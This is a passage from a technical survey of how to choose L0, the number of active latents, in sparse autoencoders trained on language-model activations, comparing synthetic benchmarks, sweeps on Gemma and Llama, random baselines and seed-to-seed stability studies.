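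### What the L1 penalty leaves untested

Plascencia's experiment doesn't test what happens at the correct L0, because none of the 200 SAEs came near it. Raising the L1 penalty $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the number of active latents from 78 to 122, although a stronger penalty should reduce it. An L1 penalty limits the total strength of the latents, and an SAE can keep that total low while using many weak ones. The count also includes any value above $10^{-8}$, so some of the active latents may have contributed almost nothing.

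The penalty favours the true dictionary over a dense one. With half the pairs nested, the true codes have a total strength of about 9 per input, compared with about 24 for the tight frame and its negatives. The difficulty may be that a one-pass encoder can't compute the true codes. The rough limit of $d/(8\ln n)$ from the discussion of uniqueness is only 1.4 active features here. A slower search could probably handle eight, since 64 dimensions is about 2.3 times $k\ln(n/k)$, a higher ratio than in the simulation where basis pursuit succeeded. Training TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ on these data would help to separate the two explanations, because they would have the right L0 but the same kind of encoder.

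Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did vary L0 directly, in a still smaller model. Bal trained a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues to store 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature present on 5% of inputs. The network dropped the ten least important features and kept 22, so the true L0 of its activations is about 1.1. TopK SAEs with 128 latents gave these results, where recovery requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9:

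| L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Lowering L0 from 13 to 4 made the reconstruction about 34 times worse but the features far better. The result at an L0 of 13 is no better than chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions would pass the test for about 11% of features. As in Plascencia's experiment, the SAEs that reconstructed best had more active latents than there were dimensions.

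The L1 SAEs in the same study also improved as L0 fell. At an L0 of 4.4, they recovered 77% of the features, which suggests that a stronger penalty might have helped in Plascencia's experiment too.

Bal's results don't identify the true L0, though. Recovery was complete at an L0 of 4, several times the true value, and Bal tried nothing lower. The 100% figure also slightly overstates recovery. The toy network stored two pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had one latent for each pair. Because the test ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, it counted both features in a pair as recovered, even though the latent was active for only one of them.

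### From synthetic data to a trained network

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a minimum requirement. Its data are sums of sparse feature directions, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a trained network could be easier in some respects. The benchmark places its feature directions almost at random, whereas training could arrange them so that features that often occur together overlap less. The level of crowding among features is also a guess. They chose a level that they estimate would match a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right correlations and hierarchy.

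The benchmark also reproduces several known results from language models, including the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction. This supports using it to compare methods, but data with a different structure might produce the same results. Improvements found on the benchmark have not yet clearly carried over to language models. The extra encoder step that worked best on the synthetic data seemed to break SAEs on language models, and weaker versions had effects too small to distinguish from noise.

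Synthetic data can still help to interpret tests run on language models. Chanin applied sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a labelled property, to the 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark. Probing accuracy agreed better with MCC than with F1. With 16 latents and a single feature to predict, its rank correlation was 0.49 with MCC and −0.22 with F1. A probe learns its own threshold, so it can ignore a latent's weak false activations. Choosing L0 by probing accuracy may therefore give a higher value than choosing it by F1.

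Every synthetic data set also defines in advance when a feature counts as present. SynthSAEBench first determines whether a feature is active and then draws its strength. In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary much more widely, and F1 fell for every kind of SAE because weak features were hard to tell from interference. With the widest spread, about a third of the draws are negative and are replaced with zero. The paper still counts those features as active, although they add nothing to the activation. A language model computes its activations without a list of active features, so even perfect recovery on synthetic data couldn't show that a language model's activations have a true L0.

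## Sweeps over L0 in language models

Researchers can look for an optimal L0 in a language model by training SAEs that differ only in L0 and comparing them. If several unrelated measures were all best at the same L0, that would be good evidence that this L0 reflects the structure of the activations themselves. So far, two measures are best at roughly the same L0, near 200, for a few layers of two small models. Other measures steadily improve or worsen as L0 rises.

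### The main sweep

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained three SAEs with different random seeds at every L0, each on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. For each SAE they computed the decoder similarity score, which in their synthetic data was lowest at the true L0. They also measured sparse probing performance on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025).

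In both models, the decoder similarity score was high at low L0 and fell steeply until an L0 of about 200. Probing performance peaked at about the same L0. Above 200, the two models differed. Llama's curve had a clear minimum, much like the synthetic one. Gemma's curve was nearly flat over a long range that included its lowest point, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the bend instead of the minimum.

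They then compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training on a billion tokens at L0s up to about 3,000. At low L0, both kinds of SAE had high similarity scores and did poorly at probing. The similarity score was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, the JumpReLU SAEs had much lower similarity scores than the BatchTopK SAEs and did much better at probing.

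Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds explain this, because training can adjust each one, while BatchTopK's single cutoff receives no gradient. The BatchTopK cutoff fell as L0 rose, as expected if weaker activations were getting through. The JumpReLU thresholds instead rose on average and became more varied.

If the best L0 depended only on the activations, the kind of SAE shouldn't matter. The gap of 50 to 100 between kinds is small in a sweep that runs to 3,000, and it may mean little where the curve is shallow, but it limits how precisely anyone can state the best L0. The value of 200 may also depend on the dictionary size. In the 50-feature synthetic model, halving the number of latents lowered the best L0 from 11 to about 7.6, and nobody has shown where the bend would be in Gemma with a much wider SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only three layers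 of Gemma and one of Llama, because sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute.

### Reading the bend

Choosing L0 from a bend in a gradual curve is as ambiguous as reading a scree plot. A scree plot at least shows every eigenvalue from a single calculation. Each point on the L0 curve requires training a new SAE, so the curve includes only the L0 values that the experimenter considered worth the compute.

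The apparent position of a bend can also depend on how far the plot extends. Suppose the score followed

$$A + \frac{B}{\text{L0}},$$

which has no special value of L0 anywhere. On a square plot scaled to fit the data, this curve still seems to turn a corner. It slopes down at 45 degrees where L0 equals $\sqrt{L_{\min}L_{\max}}$, the geometric mean of the smallest and largest values plotted. For a sweep from 10 to 3,000, that is 173. For a sweep from 10 to 300, it is 55.

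The first of these numbers is uncomfortably close to 200. However, the BatchTopK curves for Llama and for layer 12 of Gemma rise again, which a curve of this form never does. The peak in probing performance also does not depend on how the axes are drawn. The objection therefore applies mainly to layer 5 of Gemma, where the similarity curve alone is weak evidence for any particular value.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the score more for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low, than for finding the best one. They advise using it alongside probing where possible, and note that the two measures agree less well at high L0. They think the score is most useful for SAEs trained on models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist. Without such tasks, probing cannot confirm the bend.

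### What random directions would score

The similarity score needs a reference value, just as an eigenvalue does in parallel analysis. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and it is close to normally distributed when $d$ is large. The average absolute value of such a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

$$\mathbb{E}|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

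The average is 0.017 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and 0.018 for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so the average hardly varies from one random dictionary to another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plot scores of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 for layer 12 of Gemma. Even the lowest of these is higher than the score of an untrained dictionary of random directions, so a lower score doesn't always mean a better dictionary.

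Subtracting the random value also makes the effect of L0 look larger. The raw score about doubles between the best and worst SAEs, but the excess over the random value grows about sevenfold, from 0.003 to 0.023. If every latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with one shared direction, in addition to random overlaps with the other latents, the score would rise to 0.020. A similarity of 0.20 would raise it to 0.040. Even a faint shared component would therefore produce the differences in the sweep.

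The excess could also come from related concepts, such as two breeds of dog, which a network may well represent in similar directions. If 1.2% of pairs had a similarity of 0.3 and the rest were random, the score would also be 0.020, even for an SAE that had learned every feature correctly. An eigenvalue above the random value in parallel analysis is a sign of real structure, but an excess here could be real structure or a fault in the SAE, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

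The score can also fall below the random value. A dictionary with about 14 copies of each of 2,304 perpendicular directions would score 0.0004, far below anything in the sweep, even though most of its latents would be redundant.

Random directions also give a rough idea of whether an SAE could tell 200 active features apart. This estimate uses the simple one-pass encoder from the discussion of uniqueness, with features of equal strength and a threshold at half that strength. In 2,304 dimensions, interference would push about 11 of the 32,768 inactive features over the threshold if 50 features were active, and about 1,500 if 200 were active.

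A trained encoder can probably do better, and features are probably also easier to identify if the network arranges them to interfere less. But if 200 equally strong features were active in random directions, we shouldn't expect an ordinary SAE to identify them correctly, even at the right L0.

### Sparse probing in other experiments

Gao and colleagues had earlier found a similar rise and fall in scores as L0 increased. They tested SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text, fitting a separate classifier to every latent and recording the best result for each task. The score had fallen by an L0 of 512. GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions, so an L0 of 512 hardly limits the number of active latents, and many latents are active on a large share of tokens.

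Missing activations can't directly explain the lower probing scores that Gao and colleagues found at small $k$, because they fitted their classifiers to the values that latents have before TopK sets most of them to zero. The latents themselves must have been less useful. The distinction matters because a latent could point in exactly the right direction but be zero on many relevant inputs when the limit on active latents leaves no room for it. A classifier fitted to the values after TopK would then do badly even without any mixing.

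Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues and a 2025 paper on Matryoshka SAEs by Bussmann and colleagues, both of which found worse downstream performance at low L0. The evidence that L0 can be too low for probing is therefore fairly strong. It is much less clear that probing works best when L0 equals the number of features present, since probing accuracy and F1 gave different results on the SynthSAEBench data.

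Changing the encoder can matter as much as changing L0. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) point out that a standard SAE selects active latents using inner products, which grow with the length of the activation vector. Most recent language models rescale this vector before each layer uses it, so its length has little effect on later computation. Naihin and Stambler replaced the inner product with a score that depends mostly on the vector's direction.

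They trained both versions on Qwen3 8B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80. The new encoder raised the accuracy of the best single latent, averaged over eight data sets, from 0.667 to 0.813, while the reconstruction error stayed the same. The gain was still 8 to 11 percentage points at L0 values of 10 and 160, but only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B. By comparison, the probing scores on the plot for layer 12 of Gemma, which used 16 latents at a time, range only from about 0.78 to 0.84 across all values of L0. This comparison is loose because the models, tasks and numbers of latents differ.

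Naihin and Stambler found that 55,789 latents in the standard SAE had no counterpart in the new one. About 86% of these latents' activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. A standard SAE may therefore use much of its L0 on vector length.

This suggests another reason why probing might peak near 200. Length detectors account for some of the active latents, so a higher L0 allows more useful latents to be active too, even if far fewer than 200 features are present. If this explanation is right, repeating the Gemma sweep with the new encoder should move the peak to a lower L0.

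### Interpretability, steering and model output

By most measures, latents are easier for people or models to describe when L0 is low. Gao and colleagues tried to explain each latent with short token patterns, such as a particular word followed by any other token. This worked best for SAEs with many latents and few active ones. However, when they removed one latent at a time, the effects were concentrated on fewer of the model's possible next tokens as L0 rose, until L0 came close to the number of dimensions.

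Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, covering three language models, five kinds of SAE and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. They evaluated the SAEs with SAEBench, a public collection of tests. In its interpretability test, a language model writes a description of a latent and then predicts which of 14 short passages activate it. Scores on this test declined gradually as L0 rose.

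Some of this decline would happen even if the latents' directions didn't change. Ten of the 14 passages are random stretches of 21 tokens, and a latent counts as active if it exceeds 1% of its maximum anywhere in the passage. An average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens at an L0 of 50 and on 5% at an L0 of 820. If activations were independent between tokens and all exceeded the cutoff, the latent would count as active in 6% of random passages at an L0 of 50 and in 66% at an L0 of 820.

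Suppose the judge recognises the four passages chosen for their activity and marks all ten random ones as inactive. It would label about 96% of the passages correctly at an L0 of 50, but only 53% at 820. The actual effect is smaller because real activations cluster together and some are below the cutoff. Still, a low score at high L0 is not by itself good evidence of mixing.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, with target L0 values between 10 and 150. Over this narrower range, a higher L0 improved reconstruction on the 1-billion-parameter model but had little effect on interpretability scores. The latents that were active least often tended to be slightly easier to interpret.

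In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, moderate L0 values also worked best on two other SAEBench tests. The first removes latents to stop a classifier relying on a misleading association, and the second changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, while trying to leave the others unchanged. For the Qwen model, the benefit on the first test could level off at the highest L0.

Wang and colleagues also measured steering, scoring text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the chosen concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. At an L0 of 50, SAEs with more interpretable latents tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation fell to 0.18 at L0s of 160 and 320 and was slightly negative at higher L0s. Each correlation comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the one at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. These correlations don't show which L0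 steers best, so they leave open Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that a low L0 causes disappointing steering.

The choice of latent also had a large effect. Average steering scores for the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17, and rose to between 0.29 and 0.40 when Wang and colleagues selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence about its next token. They kept the best-performing selection for each SAE, which inflates the higher scores somewhat, but a fair test of L0 would still have to control for which latents the experimenter steers with.

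Measures based on the model's output give no natural stopping point for L0 below the activation's number of dimensions. Researchers usually replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the share of the loss recovered, compared with replacing the activation with zeros. In the SAEs of Wang and colleagues, this share was close to its maximum at every L0 tested.

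Gao and colleagues explain that such high figures can mislead because replacing the activations with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, yet with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. A higher L0 could still improve on that considerably, though in the synthetic experiments better reconstruction often came with worse latents.

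| Measure | What happens as L0 rises | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity score | Falls steeply to about 200, then flattens or rises | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Sparse probing, several latents | Peaks near 200 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Sparse probing, best single latent | Rises, then falls | Gao and colleagues |
| Explanation by token patterns | Gets worse, until latents become dense | Gao and colleagues |
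| Automated interpretability | Gets worse between 50 and 820 | Wang and colleagues |
| Automated interpretability | Changes little between 10 and 150 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Changing one attribute at a time | Best at moderate values | Wang and colleagues |
| Reconstruction | Improves | McDougall and colleagues |

The measures don't all peak at the same L0. There could still be a true value, because some of them would change with L0 even if the SAE's directions stayed the same. Reconstruction improves with every useful latent, and interpretability scores are higher for latents that are rarely active. The agreement between probing and the similarity score is more informative, since there is no such simple reason for either to peak near 200. But this agreement comes from one group's SAEs on four layers, and vector length could also explain the probing results.

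### The L0 of public SAEs

Most researchers use SAEs that someone else has trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 values of SAEs listed on both Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and SAELens, a software library. Most of these values were below 100. They estimate that the correct value for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is between 200 and 250, and conclude that L0 is too low in most SAEs in use.

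The newest large collections have not moved to higher values. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents a similar collection from Alibaba's Qwen team:

| Collection | Language models | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, all layers | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 10 and 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2, four layers per model | The same | 10, 50 and 150 |
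| Qwen-Scope, all layers | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 50 and 100 |

The Gemma values are targets, and the exact values vary. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* gives ranges of 10 to 20 for "small", 30 to 60 for "medium" and 60 to 150 for "large". None of the SAEs in the table has a target as high as 200.

The targets for Gemma Scope 2 are also the same for a model with 270 million parameters and one a hundred times larger, and for early and late layers. The training method holds L0 near the target. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs with the penalty

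$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\|a\|_0 - L^*\right)^2,$$

where $L^*$ is the target. Using fewer latents than the target raises this penalty just as using more does. In the synthetic experiments, JumpReLU SAEs with an ordinary penalty settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights. A quadratic penalty makes training more stable, but it removes any chance of seeing whether real activations have a similar preferred value.

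An SAE with an L0 of 100 or less can evidently still contain latents that are good enough for some practical purposes. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and the Qwen team stopped this by suppressing a single latent for Chinese text. This one example doesn't show whether the latent was free of other features, or whether a higher L0 would have given a better one. A low L0 is also practical because a person has fewer latents to read for each token.

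The L0 estimate of 200 to 250 comes from Gemma 2 and may not carry over to Gemma 3 or Qwen. A first check would not require training an SAE, because the decoder similarity score can be computed from the published dictionaries. Comparing the SAEs with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150 on four layers of each Gemma 3 model would show whether the score is still falling at 150. Finding where it levels off would require training new SAEs with a higher L0.

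## Random baselines and repeated training runs

Factor analysts guard against chance by comparing their results with unstructured data, as in parallel analysis, and by checking whether the same factors appear in a second sample. SAE researchers have adopted versions of both checks, mostly to judge SAEs after training. None of the studies below used either check to choose L0, but several trained SAEs at more than one L0, so their results suggest what would happen if someone did.

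### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three variants in which one part stays at or near its random starting values during training. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions and learns only the encoder. A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder weights and learns the thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen SAE learns both parts, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found a model's features, ordinary SAEs should beat all three variants by a wide margin.

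These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

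The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained one scored 0.90. The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but its significance tests, which cover 30 comparisons across three layers of two language models, are less clear-cut. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, did better at single-latent probing in 21 and did better at editing in 20. Training therefore usually helps, though surprisingly little on the downstream tests. With only three seeds per SAE, the significance tests could easily have missed small differences.

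The editing scores are hard to interpret because each one averages how well an edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, since it fails completely at the first and succeeds at the second. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

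The soft-frozen SAE is also much less random than its name suggests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that a latent has practically no chance of being able to reach a given feature's direction. But a latent can represent much of a feature without reaching it. If it starts along $r$, perpendicular to a feature $f$, it can move to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a similarity of only about 0.09. The soft-frozen results therefore show that the tests tolerate impure latents, not that random latents pass them. When the experimenters raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 in this example, the variance explained fell from 79% to 69%, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

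For L0 values from 80 to 320, the gaps in single-latent probing ranged from 0.001 to 0.07. Choosing the L0 with the largest gap would be unreliable, because most of these results come from one training run each. Chanin evaluated the same SAE repeatedly on this test and calculated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful.

The paper's synthetic experiment shows that an SAE with the correct L0 may still fail to recover the true features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and the SAEs had the correct L0 and dictionary size. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three kinds of SAE recovered 7%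 to 9%, mostly the most common features.

These data are very crowded. They have roughly as many dimensions as $k\ln(n/k)$, which is about 101, whereas basis pursuit succeeded earlier with nearly twice as many dimensions as $k\ln(n/k)$. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK learned the directions when the features were equally common. The same four kinds of SAE also learned better directions on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 100 than at 20, although the true L0 there is 34. For TopK, the average best cosine similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.83.

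### Tests that ignore the decoder

A random decoder may do well on probing because probing never uses the decoder. Chanin checked which tests use the decoder by damaging a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of about 125. One version has a shuffled decoder, so each latent gets another latent's direction. The other has a random encoder, with a threshold that gives nearly the same L0.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random encoder |
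|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, standard tasks | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Disrupting one class at a time | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Editing one attribute | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The three tests in the top rows depend only on when latents are active, so an SAE can pass them with completely wrong directions. The evidence for an L0 near 200 in Gemma and Llama includes a probing peak, which depends only on the encoder, and a decoder similarity score, which depends only on the decoder. Their agreement is slightly more impressive because the two measurements share no weights, but probing can't confirm that the latents point in the right directions.

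The random encoder's probing score of 0.744 is a much higher baseline than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It is about two thirds of the way from 0.5 to the original SAE's score. With thousands of random latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label. This baseline probably changes with L0, which determines how often each latent is active. Measuring it over the same L0 range as the Gemma sweep would show how much of the peak near an L0 of 200 appears without learned features.

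Some tests that use the decoder have other problems. One removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading association. On synthetic data, Chanin found that a perfect SAE scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma, two of four SAEs got worse at it as training continued. Moderate L0 values did best on this test in the sweep of 90 SAEs, but these problems make that result weak evidence in their favor.

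### Knockoffs test relevance to a label

Random comparisons can also help decide which latents matter for a task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses model-X knockoffs, a method that gives every variable a synthetic copy. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but are generated without using the labels.

1. Compute the latents for a set of labelled texts.
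2. Generate a knockoff copy of each latent.
3. Fit one classifier to the latents and the copies together.
4. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of the original's weight, giving $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
5. Keep the latents for which $W_j$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier can't tell it from its copy, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of values below $-\tau$ then estimates how many irrelevant latents lie above $\tau$. The method uses the smallest $\tau$ for which

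$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge\tau\}}\le q.$$

With $q = 0.1$, at most 10% of the selected latents should be irrelevant on average.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had values below $-\tau$. The 10% guarantee is only approximate here because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, and a latent that is zero on 95% of sentences looks quite different from such a copy.

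Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations. The test measures relevance to film reviews, so a perfect latent for French text would fail it, and a latent that mixes sentiment with another feature could pass. Repeating the test at several values of L0 would not identify the best value, because splitting a sentiment latent in two could raise the number of latents selected without improving anything.

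### What parallel analysis for L0 would involve

A version of parallel analysis for L0 would need null data with the same dimensions as the activations but without the structure of interest. Researchers would train SAEs on both datasets over a range of L0 values and raise L0 as long as another active latent helps more on the real activations than on the null data.

This comparison is necessary because additional latents reduce the error on pure noise too. Suppose 768-dimensional noise has equal variance in every direction, and an SAE with 16,384 random directions uses the $k$ with the largest inner products. Let $S$ be the sum of the squares of the $k$ largest among 16,384 standard normal values. The reconstruction, scaled as well as possible, then explains a share of the variance of about

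$$\frac{S}{S+768}.$$

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK SAEs of the same size on GPT-2, so we can put their results beside this calculation:

| L0 | Variance explained, GPT-2 | Variance explained, pure noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.2% | 30% |
| 48 | 88.2% | 37% |
| 64 | 89.2% | 43% |
| 80 | 90.2% | 47% |

The SAEs explain far more variance in the real activations than in noise at every L0, so comparing totals gives no reason to stop adding latents. Going from 32 to 48 latents adds two percentage points on GPT-2 and about seven on noise, so a rule that compares gains would stop before 32. This resembles shadowing, because the strongest latents leave little variance for later ones to explain.

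We could instead measure each gain as a share of the remaining error. Raising L0 from 32 to 48 removes about 14% of the remaining error on GPT-2 and 10% on noise, and each later step removes 8% or 9% on both. That might suggest an L0 near 48, but the calculation is rough. Real activations are nothing like noise with equal variances, so a more realistic null could easily change the answer.

| Null data | What they keep | What they remove |
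|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate shuffled across tokens | Each coordinate's distribution | All dependence between coordinates |
| Normal data with matching mean and covariance | Variances and correlations | Sparsity and other structure in higher moments |
| Activations of an untrained network | The text and the network's architecture | Everything the network learned |

Shuffling is the closest baseline to ordinary parallel analysis, but it removes too much structure. Real activations would beat shuffled ones whenever their coordinates are correlated, even if no sparse features exist. The result would also depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream.

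Matched normal data provide a better test of sparsity. The two triangle data sets have the same normal null although their L0 values differ, so an SAE that does better on one of them must be using higher moments. Covariance alone can make a considerable difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, frozen directions drawn with the covariance of real activations explained 57% of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma, compared with 43% for uniformly random directions. The null vectors should probably also have the same lengths as real activations, because otherwise an SAE might beat the null only by having latents that detect length.

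Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, though not to choose L0, and found that far fewer latents recurred from one training run to another than with a trained network. Many latents still had good automated descriptions, which agrees with a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues. An untrained network's activations still carry information about which token it received, and a latent for one word is easy to describe. Comparing L0 between trained and untrained networks would show how many more latents training makes worthwhile. This comparison could undercount the active features, however, because a trained network also represents the tokens themselves.

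These comparisons would give one average L0, not a count for each token. To get one, we could use the null data to set a cutoff strength for each latent, then count the latents above their cutoffs on each real token. L0 would then be measured instead of chosen in advance. The strongest latents would still raise the cutoffs for the others. If we removed them and recalculated the cutoffs, the count might keep growing, as it did when Dobriban and Owen used deflation.

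### Replication across samples and seeds

A split-half study divides a sample of people at random, runs a factor analysis on each half and compares the results. The usual measure is Ledyard Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a factor has loadings $a_i$ in one half and $b_i$ in the other, the coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two lists. For loadings of (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0.2, 0), it is 0.96. By a common convention, values above 0.95 mean that the factors are effectively the same, and values from 0.85 to 0.94 mean that they are fairly similar. To choose the number of factors, a researcher can keep the largest number for which every factor has a good match in the other half.

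SAE researchers compare decoder directions with the same formula, but usually accept a similarity of 0.7. Two random directions almost never reach this in hundreds of dimensions, but the standard is still lenient, since only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Most studies also train every SAE on the same data in the same order and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. These studies test whether the result depends on the starting weights, while split-half replication tests whether it depends on the sample.

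Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. On one layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while a larger dictionary or a higher L0 reduced it.

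Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a match. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three on Pythia-70M at each L0 and required a match in both of the others. Both studies compared only decoder directions:

| Study | Kind of SAE | L0 | Stable latents |
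|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 62%, 56%, 52%, 50% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | JumpReLU | 29, 58, 93 | 62%, 62%, 60% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | L1 penalty | 62, 91 | 81%, 76% |
| Lim and colleagues | TopK | 64, 128, 256 | 64%, 56%, 3% |

Stability doesn't peak at an intermediate L0 in any of these experiments. Choosing L0 by stability would select the lowest value tested, and for JumpReLU the differences are too small to guide a choice.

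The synthetic experiments suggest why dictionaries might differ more between training runs when L0 is too high. Many dictionaries can fit the activations equally well above the true L0, so each run may learn a different one, but below it every run might learn the same mixtures of features. A sharp fall in agreement between runs as L0 increases could therefore show that L0 is too high, but runs could also agree when L0 is too low.

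The sharpest fall is between an L0 of 128 and 256 on Pythia-70M, which has only 512 dimensions. At 256, 69% of the latents were never active, and even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the 0.7 threshold with one based on chance, which brings their study closer to parallel analysis. For each L0, they measured how similar latents are to randomly chosen others and used the 95th percentile of these similarities as the cutoff. This raised the share of matches at 256 to between 13% and 15%, still far below the level at 64 or 128.

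The training method can matter more than L0. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. At every L0 from 40 to 320, under 10% of decoder directions had a match, and under 2% of latents passed the stricter test that includes the encoder. Their dictionaries were twice as large as those of Lim and colleagues, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Adding a penalty on the squared weights raised the share passing the stricter test to about 35% of live latents, but at an L0 of 40 it left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive.

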